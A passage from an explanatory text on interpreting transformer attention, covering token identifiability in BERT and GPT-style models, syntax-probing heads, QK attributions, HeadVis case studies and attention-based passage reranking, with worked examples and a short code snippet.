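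|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

By this measure, less than a third of a typical vector came from its own token after one layer, and about a tenth after the last layer. In a text of 58 tokens, a tenth is still about six times what each token would contribute if all contributed equally, and in 70 percent of positions no other token contributed more. The label on a row is therefore usually the best single word for the vector, but it describes the vector's whole content poorly.

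In the later layers, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs also kept more of their own input than determiners, prepositions and pronouns. Most of the added context came from nearby words, but distant words had more influence in deeper layers. In one example, the vector at "fit" came to include information from its object, "strategy", and from the other "fit" in the paraphrase. The words around the separator between the two sentences contributed most to BERT's classification token, probably because BERT was trained partly to judge whether one sentence followed another.

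These percentages measure sensitivity, which isn't quite the same as content. A weak gradient doesn't rule out dependence, and using only the size of each response ignores whether responses reinforce or cancel each other. Brunner and colleagues did not explain how a vector can be so mixed and still identify its word so well.

A later result on GPT-style models makes the high identification rate less surprising. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that two different prompts almost never give the same vector at the last position. The paper also recovered prompts exactly from the vectors of a single layer, by going through the positions in order and trying candidate tokens until one reproduced the vector. On GPT-2, this method recovered every token in 100 prompts of 20 tokens each. In principle, the vector at the last word determines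 every earlier word in the prompt, including words that have no bearing on it. Recovering a word from a vector is therefore weak evidence that the vector represents that word. Recovery with a linear map is stronger evidence, because it requires the information to be in a form that is easy to read.

### Why the last layer is a poor choice in GPT-style models

BERT was trained to fill in hidden tokens, which gives some reason to expect the vector at each position to stay tied to its own word. A GPT-style model is trained to predict the next token from each position, so the vector shifts toward that next token. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) tracked this shift in Gemma-2-2B by comparing the vectors after each layer directly with the model's vocabulary. In a passage containing "musical chord into the intensities", the vector at "chord" matched "chord"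 until layer 9 and matched the next word, "into", from layer 18. Across 1,000 Wikipedia sequences, the shift came at around layer 17 of 26, though the layer varied by token. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed similar shifts.

Someone who compares word embeddings from the last layer of such a model may therefore be comparing its predictions of what comes after each word. For example, "chord" and "walked" could look alike because "into" can follow both.

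Between the two stages, the closest vocabulary entries were often meaningless, such as "lenker" and "BoxDecoration". This doesn't prove that the word had disappeared, since Brunner and colleagues' direct lookup also failed in layers where a trained map succeeded. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) trained such maps for Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models, and searched the whole vocabulary. The maps identified words very well in the earliest layers, worst around the middle, somewhat better after that and worse again near the end. The middle layers also did badly on many tests of sentence meaning, so a layer where the word is harder to identify does not necessarily represent meaning better.

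This test is harder to interpret when a word is split into several tokens. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers to identify the current and preceding tokens from a vector. Accuracy for both dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a split word, but not at other tokens. They suggest that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole word. If so, failing to identify "astern" is a good sign, because the vector should represent "northeastern" instead. The evidence for this interpretation is incomplete. When they used the drop to find units in Wikipedia text, 44.9 percent of the sequences found for Llama-2-7b were split words or names, but only 5 percent of those for Llama-3-8b were.

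In a GPT-style model, a sensible starting point is the embedding of the word's last piece, taken from a layer after the pieces have merged but before the embedding shifts to representing the next word. The range of suitable layers varies by model, so it helps to train a linear map for each layer on a few hundred sentences and check in which layers unsplit words can still be identified.

### Comparing the vectors after each head

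The vectors can also show relations between words that the attention table doesn't contain. Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, took the output of each head in BERT for texts of 128 tokens. With one 64-number vector per row in a matrix H, they computed

$$S=HH^{\top}$$

Each entry of S is the dot product of the vectors the head produced at two positions. A high entry means the head gave the two positions similar content, even if neither attended to the other.

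Suppose a BERT-style head reads "the cat slept" with the value vectors from the first worked example, and both "cat" and "slept" put 0.90 of their weight on "the":

| Position | Weight on "the" | Weight on "cat" | Weight on "slept" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | (2.75, 0.95) |
| slept | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 | (2.74, 0.96) |

The weights between "cat" and "slept" are only 0.05 and 0.04, yet the two words' outputs are nearly identical. Brunner and colleagues also proved that, for long texts, different rows of attention weights can lead to the same output.

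Halevi and colleagues found that the attention tables of nearly all heads in BERT's last layers were similar, with most of the weight on full stops, commas and other separators. The similarity matrices differed more between heads. In a text about airport policing, one head in the last layer paired distant repetitions such as "airport" and "airports", while another paired "war" with "government" and "1974". Similarities were spread across the whole text in the early layers, became very local in the middle layers, and then widened to cover words in the same sentence. In each text, a head's strongest pairs tended to share one token, which usually differed between heads.

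Some of these patterns may come from the length of the vectors. A dot product grows with both length and agreement in direction, and Halevi and colleagues chose it to capture both. But one unusually long vector will have high scores with many others and look central to the head's activity. Dividing each entry by the lengths of its two vectors gives the cosine similarity, and a pair that stands out on both measures is more convincing. The preference for pairs within a sentence also needs a more careful baseline than the 33 percent that Halevi and colleagues used for texts of three or four sentences. If three sentences have 64, 32 and 32 tokens, random pairs fall within one sentence about 37 percent of the time.

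The matrix is symmetric, so it can't show which of two words drew on the other. It also leaves out the residual connection, and two words with similar outputs from one head may still have very different contextual embeddings.

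## Reading relations between words from single attention heads

In "she read the book", a large weight from "book" to "read" may suggest that the head links direct objects to their verbs. The same weight would appear if the head attended to the nearest verb or to the word two places back. To tell these explanations apart, researchers score the head on thousands of words whose grammatical relations people have labelled.

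### Scoring a head on labelled text

Clark and colleagues treated each of BERT's 144 heads as a classifier that needs no training. Given word i, the head's answer is whichever other word has the most weight in row i of the merged word table W:

$$\text{answer}(i)=\arg\max_{j\neq i}W_{ij}$$

They checked the answers on Wall Street Journal articles labeled with each word's parent, the word it depends on grammatically. The parent of "book" is "read", and the parent of "the" is "book". (Linguists call the parent a "head", a term unrelated to attention heads.) An attention head's accuracy on a relation is the share of words in that relation for which its answer is correct.

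Clark and colleagues scored each head in both directions, from a word to its parent and from the parent to the word. In a GPT-style model, the causal mask allows attention only from the later word in a pair to the earlier one, so the link between "the" and a later "book" can appear only in the row for "book".

A head's accuracy means little on its own, because English word order makes the parents of many words easy to guess. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, using the distance that worked best for that relation.

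| Link | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct object to verb | 86.8% | 40.0% (two words back) |
| Determiner to noun | 94.3% | 51.7% (next word) |
| Preposition to its object | 76.3% | 34.6% (two words on) |
| Passive auxiliary to verb | 82.5% | 40.5% (next word) |
| Subject to verb | 58.5% | 45.5% (next word) |
| Verb particle to verb | 99.1% | 91.4% (previous word) |
| Noun in a compound to main noun | 70.4% | 70.2% (next word) |
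| All relations | 34.5% | 26.3% (next word) |

The results for direct objects and determiners both rule out heads that work by distance alone. No single distance gets even half of the direct objects right. "The" comes directly before its noun about half the time, and the determiner head also finds the noun when adjectives come between them, as in "the old wooden door".

For noun compounds, the best head scores practically the same as a rule that always picks the next word, so the comparison gives no evidence of grammar. The same head is also the best for passive auxiliaries, where it is right twice as often as the next-word rule, so it evidently does more than attend to the next word. Verb particles, such as "up" in "gave up", have the highest accuracy in the table but a fairly small advantage over the rule.

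No head did well across all relations, so seeing how BERT represents a sentence's grammar requires combining heads. A single head should be read only for the relation on which it did well.

Human labels also depend on convention. For possessives, one BERT head attends from the "'s", while in the labels the relation attaches to the word before it. Clark and colleagues counted the head's version as correct, so its accuracy was 80.5 percent, compared with 47.7 percent for the best fixed-distance baseline. Stricter scoring would have missed the head's quite regular behavior.

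### What the scores leave open

A head can beat a fixed-distance baseline without responding to the relation itself. For example, a head that attended from every noun to the nearest earlier verb would find the verbs of most direct objects, at varying distances, even though it didn't distinguish objects from other nouns. This nearest-verb rule would be a stronger baseline.

The test also includes only words that stand in the relation. It measures how often the head links a direct object to its verb, but a reader looking at a new sentence sees a link from a noun to a verb and has to decide whether the noun is the verb's object. Suppose a text contains 100 direct objects and 200 other nouns. If the head links 87 of the objects to their verbs and 60 of the other nouns to some verb, only 87 of the 147 links, or 59 percent, connect a verb with its object. Judging a head for this use therefore requires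 counting its false alarms too.

In BERT's direct-object head, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator token. The scoring rule ignores that token, so it would link even these words to another word. A table of links therefore needs a minimum attention weight.

### Which words refer to the same thing

The same method works for coreference, the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Emma" and a later "she". Clark and colleagues checked whether the main word of each such expression attended most to the main word of an earlier expression for the same person or thing. They used texts of at most 128 tokens.

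| Method | All | Pronouns | Names | Other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest earlier expression | 27% | 29% | 29% | 19% |
| Nearest with the same main word | 52% | 47% | 67% | 40% |
| One head in BERT's fifth layer | 65% | 64% | 73% | 58% |
| Four hand-written rules | 69% | 70% | 77% | 60% |

The head beats the same-word rule by 13 points overall and by 18 points for ordinary nouns, so it must do more than match repeated words. Clark and colleagues show it linking near-synonyms. The hand-written rules, which check for matching text, number, gender and person, still do slightly better. The head could reach its score of 65 percent by combining a few such cues, so the score isn't evidence that BERT has a deeper way of working out which expressions refer to the same thing. A neural system built for this task reached about 83 percent at the time, but on longer texts and with a different method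 of finding the expressions.

### Combining the heads with a trained probe

Since each head covers only a few relations, Clark and colleagues also measured what all 144 contain together. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal values as input and leaves the model unchanged. For each word j, it gives every other word i a probability of being the parent:

$$p(i\mid j)\propto\exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144}w_k\,\alpha^k_{ij}+u_k\,\alpha^k_{ji}\right)$$

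Here α<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub> is the attention weight from i to j in head k, and the probe learns only one coefficient for each head in each direction, 288 in total. A larger version makes these coefficients depend on the GloVe vectors of the two words, so it can rely mostly on the determiner head for a pair like "the" and "cat".

| What the probe receives | Correct parents |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always guess the next word) | 26% |
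| Attention from a BERT with random layers, and word vectors | 30% |
| Word vectors and distances, without BERT | 58% |
| BERT's attention alone | 61% |
| BERT's attention and word vectors | 77% |

The simple probe scored 61 percent and the best single head 34.5 percent, which shows that grammatical information is spread over many heads. However, a small network without BERT reached 58 percent, only 3 points below the probe. The 77 percent result is better evidence because it is 19 points above that network.

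The random version of BERT tests whether the probe learned grammar by itself. Its score of 30 percent shows that a probe of this design needs useful attention weights to do well. The score doesn't measure everything word vectors can contribute, because this probe uses them only to select which heads to rely on.

A probe that recovers grammar from the attention weights doesn't show that BERT does the same. Jain and Wallace had disputed that attention explains a model's predictions. Clark and colleagues replied that they wanted to know what the model had learned, and that a head that tracks grammar would be a finding even if the model didn't always use it.

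Later research has mostly confirmed that such heads exist. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) describes grammatical heads as amply shown in language models and translation models. There is less evidence on their effects. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on what transformers know about syntax. Only 19 percent of the studies intervened on the model, and BERT and its variants supplied 58 percent of the results.

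Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) applied the classifier method to GPT-style models throughout their training in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*. Attention that follows grammatical links appeared quite suddenly early in training, and scores on a test of grammatical judgement improved afterwards. They also zeroed the weights of one head at a time and measured how well the model's word probabilities still predicted human reading times. Zeroing the heads that matched grammar best had no consistent effect across models. This is a reason not to infer a head's importance from its accuracy, although reading times are only one measure of what a head does.

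### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

The classifier method shows where a head attends but not why. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced QK attributions, named after queries and keys, to explain this. The method relies on attention scores being bilinear, so doubling the vector at either position doubles the score. If each vector is a sum of parts, the score is a sum over all pairs of parts, one from each vector.

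The parts come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and researchers label them by looking at texts in which they are active. Let x be the vector at the attending position, with feature f<sub>m</sub> present at strength a<sub>m</sub>, and y the vector at the other position, with strengths b<sub>n</sub>. If W<sub>Q</sub> and W<sub>K</sub> are the matrices that produce queries and keys, the score is

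$$\frac{(W_Qx)\cdot(W_Ky)}{\sqrt d}=\sum_{m,n}a_m\,b_n\,\frac{(W_Qf_m)\cdot(W_Kf_n)}{\sqrt d}$$

plus terms for constants and for whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. In many current models, the matrices also depend on the tokens' positions, so distance affects the result as well.

In this made-up case, the second "Aunt" in a text attends to an earlier "Sally". Each cell is the product of two features' strengths and a number for how well the head matches those features.

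| At "Aunt" / at "Sally" | Name of an aunt or uncle (3) | Any first name (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of an aunt or uncle comes next (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Constant part (1) | 1 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 |

A single pair contributes 3.0 of the total score of 3.8. The table of attention weights would show only that "Aunt" attends to "Sally", while the split attributes most of the score to "Sally" being an aunt's name and a little to its being a name.

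### Aunt Sally

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". An earlier version of their analysis had shown that the final position drew on the first "Sally", but not why it attended there.

In the explanation's first stage, some heads attend from the first "Sally" to the "Aunt" just before it. Their scores come mainly from "first name" features at "Sally" and features for a title before a name at "Aunt". These heads copy information from "Aunt" to "Sally", so the vector at "Sally" now encodes that this is an aunt's name. In the second stage, other heads attend from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally" through two kinds of match, one for any name and one specifically for names of aunts and uncles.

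To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads compute their attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt. This is much better evidence than a large attention weight, because it connects the model's answer to a particular reason for attending.

They had to alter about 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads to get this effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start attending to it instead. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed fewer than half as many changes. Disabling a single head can therefore have little effect even if the model normally relies on it.

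One weight can also have several causes, each adding to the score independently. If "Aunt Mary Sue" replaces "Aunt Sally", the second "Mary" attends to "Sue" partly because "Sue" followed "Mary" earlier, and partly because both positions concern the name of an aunt.

### Choosing the right option

In another test, the model had to say when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. A "correct answer" feature was active at 1945. This feature matched both the constant part of the query at the final position and the features there that signal an upcoming multiple-choice answer. These heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the model has to choose one.

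Kamath and colleagues weakened the feature across option B and added it to A or C, and the model's answer changed as this account predicts. They could not fully explain how the model identified 1945 as correct, because much of that step was in the part of the vectors that the autoencoder did not capture.

The LessWrong forum post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that this can't be the main mechanism in general. If the options come before the question, a GPT-style model can't identify the correct one while processing them. Yet three Llama 3 models that scored at least 90 percent in either order used nearly the same heads for both, and the most influential heads were identical. The post notes that one head may take part in two different mechanisms, so the result doesn't refute the account for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the researchers changed the feature directly.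 It does suggest that Llama models can choose an option without marking it as correct in advance.

### Heads that respond to agreement or conflict

The same attention weight can mean opposite things in different heads. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group when they conflicted. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads shifted their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

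The same heads responded to whether "18+5=23" was correct. The match involved a feature for numbers five apart, and Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that the model first calculated the sum. In a head of the second group, strong attention from "red" to "banana" would mean that the two don't belong together, though a reader might conclude that the model associates them.

### Scores do not explain the competition

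QK attributions explain a score, but the weight also depends on the scores at every other position. In the first worked example, "cat" had a score of 2 and a weight of 0.665, while the other two positions had scores of 1 and 0. If the score of "slept" were 4 instead of 1, the weight of "cat" would fall to 0.117, but the explanation of the score of "cat" would be the same. A pair of features that adds the same amount to every position's score may also look important in the attribution while leaving all the weights unchanged.

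Kamath and colleagues can also calculate the attributions at competing positions, but they have to search through them by hand. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, found that such competition is common. They wrote the outputs of heads in GPT-2 small as rules about pairs of features. In their illustration, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" makes "English" more likely, unless the city is Montreal. The head also attends to Montreal, but what it copies from there makes "English" less likely.

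More than a quarter of the first-layer features examined had an exception of this kind. A few worked by counting, so the outcome depended on which of two patterns occurred more often. Looking at the texts where a feature is most active tends to miss both, because the feature is inactive in the exceptions.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, take the competition into account by explaining the weight itself. Their method, ACC++, splits the vector at a position into the contributions of earlier heads and feed-forward parts, then splits each contribution along the directions the head responds to. It ranks these pieces by their effect on the weight after the softmax. It then removes them one by one, recalculating the whole row each time, until the weight drops below a threshold, and identifies the removed pieces as those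 that caused the head to attend.

This needs no autoencoder, but the pieces are unlabeled. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each piece and tested whether the description could identify texts where the piece was strong. By this fairly lenient test, 63 percent of the pieces were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B. All three models are small, and the share was lowest in the largest, Gemma-2 2B.

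### Testing for a feature chosen in advance

When a researcher already suspects what a head matches on, there is a simpler method. Lee and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 under the name contrastive covariances. It compares queries paired with keys that share a property with queries paired with keys that don't, while keeping everything else as similar as possible:

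$$\Delta C=\text{mean}\left(qk^\top\mid\text{match}\right)-\text{mean}\left(qk^\top\mid\text{no match}\right)$$

Suppose queries and keys have two numbers each. The first is 1 for animals and −1 for fruits, and the second is always 1. The matching pairs are (1, 1) with (1, 1) and (−1, 1) with (−1, 1). The other pairs are (1, 1) with (−1, 1) and (−1, 1) with (1, 1). Averaging the products gives

$$\Delta C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

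The second number cancels out because it has nothing to do with the category, leaving the direction in which the head compares categories. With real vectors, singular value decomposition, a standard matrix operation, extracts these directions separately for queries and keys and shows how many there are.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small attention heads trained on artificial data with known properties. The method recovered the right number of directions when the head had enough dimensions for all of them. When two properties together needed more dimensions than the head had, the head encoded them in shared directions and the method's count was wrong.

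They then gave Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B lists of items followed by a category, such as fruits, and chose heads that attend to the items in that category. Each of five categories took up a single direction. Swapping the category part of two keys, such as those of a fruit and an animal, moved much of the attention from one to the other, while swapping five random directions moved far less. Some attention did not move, so the heads must also match on something else.

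In a second experiment, the prompt listed nine objects and their boxes and asked where one object was. Some heads located the box using both the object's position in the list and its identity. Two or three directions encoded the position, and nine or ten encoded the identity. Swapping both the position and the identity moved most of the attention to a different box, and swapping only one moved less.

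The directions also let a reader divide a score into a part for the place, a part for the object and a remainder. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the place part wrongly favoured one box and the object part wrongly favoured another. A table of final weights could easily hide both errors. If the two sets of directions overlap, the division depends on which part is extracted first.

Unlike QK attributions, this method needs no autoencoder, but it can only test properties that someone has thought of and can write matching and non-matching examples for. These properties also may not correspond to units that the model uses.

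### One head on many kinds of text

All these tests use text chosen for one question. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a viewer for checking what a head does on ordinary text. The viewer shows the examples from a large body of text in which the head is most active, groups similar queries and keys, and calculates QK attributions for any pair of tokens. They applied it to heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

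Earlier research on how the model tracks line lengths had already described one early head, which attends from a line break to a previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also attends from the last part of a split word to an earlier part, such as from "ability" to "interpret". In years such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776", it attends from "776" to "1". The queries, keys and outputs for the three behaviours form separate clusters, which suggests that the head does three unrelated things and that a score on one would not measure the other two.

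When Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The pattern had seemed to cover 1000 to 1999, because the tokenizer splits all these years the same way and the feature pairs suggested the same range. Neither the examples nor the attributions had revealed the cutoff. Anyone who proposes a rule for a head should therefore test inputs at the edges of the rule.

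Another head attends from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". The attribution pairs a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head matches the rhyme, then copies the line break to predict what comes next.

The head that chooses answers to multiple-choice questions seems to attend more generally to whatever content the model has marked as relevant and copy it, including in sentiment classification and in dialogue between two speakers. None of the examples where it was most active were multiple-choice questions. The model marks this content with different features, which are nearly unrelated in its main vectors but become similar in this head's keys. Luger and colleagues think the head has one general function, though they have examined only a handful of examples and lack a description precise enough to test.

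### A head that attends to the exception

The hardest case in HeadVis is a head that mostly links places, people and teams. It attends from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known as a Net. In sentences that Luger and colleagues wrote themselves, it attends from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, who played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia in a list of otherwise European countries.

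They then generated 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in a named country, although one of them is not. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

In the model's main vectors, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 after subtracting the overall mean. The head's query and key matrices change this similarity to −0.47, while the similarity between a country and cities elsewhere is about zero. A country's own cities therefore get low scores, and the foreign city receives more weight because the softmax weights must sum to one. A reader who took the largest weight as a sign that two places belong together would almost always be wrong.

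Attention weights were harder to interpret in ordinary text. In one passage, 0.87 of the attention weight from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" went to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The word "a" itself doesn't explain this. According to the attribution, the score came mainly from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambia feature at "a".

The passage was about a trip to Zambia and had mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. A head in an earlier layer had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and written Zambia features into the vector at "a". The later head then compared "Ivory Coast" with Zambia, detected the mismatch, and attended to "a" because the Zambia information was there.

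When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With Lusaka, Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, higher than for Zambia but far below the original value. The mismatch explains why the weight is so low for Zambia, and something specific to Ivory Coast must account for much of the rest of the drop. Luger and colleagues also found many examples for this head that don't fit the pattern, so they regard the pattern as only part of what the head does with places.

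## Reading how the words of a question relate to each other and to a document

The rows and columns of a head's attention table that belong to the question tokens show how the head relates the words of the question to each other. For "cheap flights to Paris", with one token per word, these form a table of four rows and four columns. Each row of this smaller table usually adds up to less than one, because some of the weight goes to tokens outside the question, such as separators, instructions or a document.

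Suppose that in one head of a BERT-style model, "flights" gives 0.30 of its attention weight to "Paris", and "Paris" gives 0.10 to "flights". The mean for the pair is 0.20. Suppose also that words in the question receive 0.5 of the weight from "flights", 0.4 from "Paris" and 0.9 from "cheap". Rescaling the "flights" and "Paris" rows to sum to one over the question's words raises the pair's weights to 0.60 and 0.25, and their mean to 0.425.

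| Pair | First to second | Second to first | Plain mean | Mean after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flights, Paris | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.425 |
| cheap, flights | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.317 |

The plain mean ranks "cheap" and "flights" as closer than "flights" and "Paris", but rescaling reverses that order. The plain mean is lower for words that attend mostly to something outside the question. Rescaling removes this effect, but it has the same drawback as rescaling after dropping special tokens. Reporting the weights in both directions, along with the share of each word's weight that stays inside the question, is safer because readers can then work out either mean.

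### Why an attention weight is not a correlation

Attention weights differ from correlation coefficients, although a square table of either can look the same. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together over many observations. Unlike an attention weight, it is the same in both directions, ranges from −1 to 1, and doesn't change when someone adds a third quantity to the table.

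Attention weights have a direction, so "flights" can attend to "Paris" three times as much as "Paris" attends to "flights". They are also never negative, and a weight near zero doesn't mean that two words are unrelated. For example, one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended from a country to foreign cities and gave low weights to the cities in that country.

Each weight also depends on the rest of its row. Adding another word that matched "flights" as strongly as "Paris" does would lower the weight on "Paris" from 0.30 to 0.30 / 1.30 = 0.23. The cosine similarity between a head's output vectors for two words is closer to a correlation than an attention weight is, because it is symmetric and can be negative.

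### One direction only in GPT-style models

In a GPT-style model, the causal mask allows attention between two different words only from the later word to the earlier one, so only that weight should count. Averaging the weight of 0.10 from "Paris" to "flights" with the zero in the other direction would halve it to 0.05.

Rescaling also works badly at the start of the question. Among the question tokens, "cheap" can attend only to itself, so its rescaled weight on itself is 1 whatever the head does. The second word can attend to only two question tokens. Comparisons between rows therefore need the correction for row length, and a strong link near the start of a question may just reflect a lack of alternatives.

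### From the question to a passage

Researchers have studied attention from questions to documents mostly through reranking. A search system first finds candidate passages with a fast method, then a reranker reorders them by relevance. Attention-based rerankers place all the passages in one prompt, followed by the question, and measure the attention from the question's tokens to each passage. The passages come first because the causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones.

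For a head h, a question q and a passage d, the score is

$$s_h(q,d)=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t\in q}\ \sum_{j\in d}a^h_{tj}$$

We can measure how much a question attends to a passage by summing the attention weights across the passage's tokens (the columns) and averaging those sums over the question's tokens (the rows). The same rule is used to merge word pieces. Suppose a question has two tokens and a passage has three. If the first question token gives the passage tokens weights of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05, and the second gives them 0.05, 0.10 and 0, the sums are 0.35 and 0.15. Their average is 0.25, so a quarter of the question's attention in this head goes to the passage.

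Averaging the rows first gives a score for each word of the passage, here 0.075, 0.15 and 0.025. These are the numbers behind most pictures of a document with the relevant words highlighted. With the attention weights from the transformers library, both scores take three lines:

```python
rows = outputs.attentions[layer][0, head][q_start:q_end]  # question tokens
token_scores = rows.mean(dim=0)            # one score per token in the prompt
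passage_score = token_scores[d_start:d_end].sum()
```

Averaging attention over the question tokens hides differences between their rows. In "Who wrote Emma?", the model computes the query at "who" without access to "Emma", so the row for "who" can't depend on which book the question is about, while the rows from "Emma" onward can. Keeping the rows separate shows which question word attends to which passage word, though a later row may reflect the whole question up to that token.

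The passages also share the same total weight. Adding a second relevant passage can lower the score of the first, so the score ranks passages within one prompt but doesn't measure relevance on a fixed scale. In a BERT-style ranker that processes one passage at a time, the passage shares the weight only with the question and the special tokens. Such a model also has a second block of weights, from the passage to the question. Its relevance score normally comes from the vector at the classification token, not from either block.

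### Subtracting the attention of an empty question

Some passages receive a lot of attention whatever the question is, because they are long, contain much punctuation or stand in a favourable place in the prompt. Chen, Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, corrected for this in a method called in-context re-ranking. It adds up the scores from all heads, runs the same passages again with "N/A" in place of the question, and subtracts the second result from the first:

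$$\text{calibrated score}(q,d)=s(q,d)-s(\text{"N/A"},d)$$

If a long passage scores 0.30 with the real question and 0.25 with "N/A", its calibrated score is 0.05. A short passage with scores of 0.20 and 0.08 gets 0.12 and ranks above it. The method also filters out tokens with outlying scores. The second run takes little extra computation, because the model can reuse the keys and values it stored for the passages.

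Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, tested how well calibration removes the advantage of long passages. They collected over 4,000 cases in which the relevant passage was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. With all of Llama 3.1 8B's heads and no calibration, the relevant passage scored higher than the longest irrelevant one in only 31 percent of cases. Calibration raised this to 59 percent, so the long passage still scored higher about four times in ten. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 27 and 57 percent.

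The order of the candidates also affects the scores. When Tran and colleagues reversed it on 15 search tasks, the average nDCG@10 of the all-heads method for Llama fell from 50.2 to 48.1. On one task, finding duplicate questions, it fell from 78.7 to 62.3. nDCG@10 is out of 100 and rises as relevant passages move towards the top of the first ten.

### Choosing heads with labelled examples

Using all heads includes many that have nothing to do with finding relevant text. Wenhao Wu and colleagues had already identified what they called retrieval heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. They counted how often each head gave its largest weight to the token in the hidden sentence that the model was producing. This method finds heads that help copy text word for word, but it may miss heads that find a paraphrase.

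In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (June 2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues instead looked for heads that attend from the question to the relevant passage, which they named QRHeads. To find them, they needed questions with labelled relevant passages, but no answers. They calculated each head's passage score, as defined above, for the relevant passages, averaged it over the examples, and kept the heads with the highest averages. They used either 70 questions about chat histories or 128 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. For models with under 10 billion parameters, they kept 16 heads.

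The choice of heads made a large difference for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Heads used | Search tasks, shuffled passages (nDCG@10) | Chat histories (recall, %) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 37.5 | 59.8 |
| All heads | 42.8 | 73.2 |
| 16 copying heads | 43.4 | 81.5 |
| 16 QR heads | 47.5 | 85.6 |

Recall is the share of relevant passages that reach the top of the list. Even random heads did fairly well, which suggests that many heads respond to relevance to some degree. When Zhang and colleagues selected heads by attention from the question but used the artificial haystack examples, the search score was 46.8. So most of the gain over the copying heads came from measuring attention from the question, and only a little came from using more natural text.

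The selection was also fairly stable. Three separate sets of 128 questions each produced a list of 64 heads, and any two lists shared at least 50. QR heads and copying heads are mostly different, with only 8 in common among the top 32 of each.

### Heads that separate the right passage from similar ones

A head can give the relevant passage a lot of attention and give a misleading passage even more. Selecting heads by the first number alone would miss this. Tran and colleagues therefore chose what they call CoRe heads, short for contrastive retrieval heads, with a score that compares the relevant passage d⁺ with the irrelevant ones:

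$$S(h)=\frac{e^{s_h(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s_h(q,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_{d^-}e^{s_h(q,d^-)/\tau}}$$

The constant τ controls how much small differences affect the contrastive score. Suppose head A gives the relevant passage 0.30 and a distractor 0.40, while head B gives them 0.10 and 0.02. Zhang and colleagues' rule ranks A higher because 0.30 is more than 0.10. With τ = 0.1, the contrastive score is higher for B (0.69) than for A (0.27), and B is the head that orders the two passages correctly.

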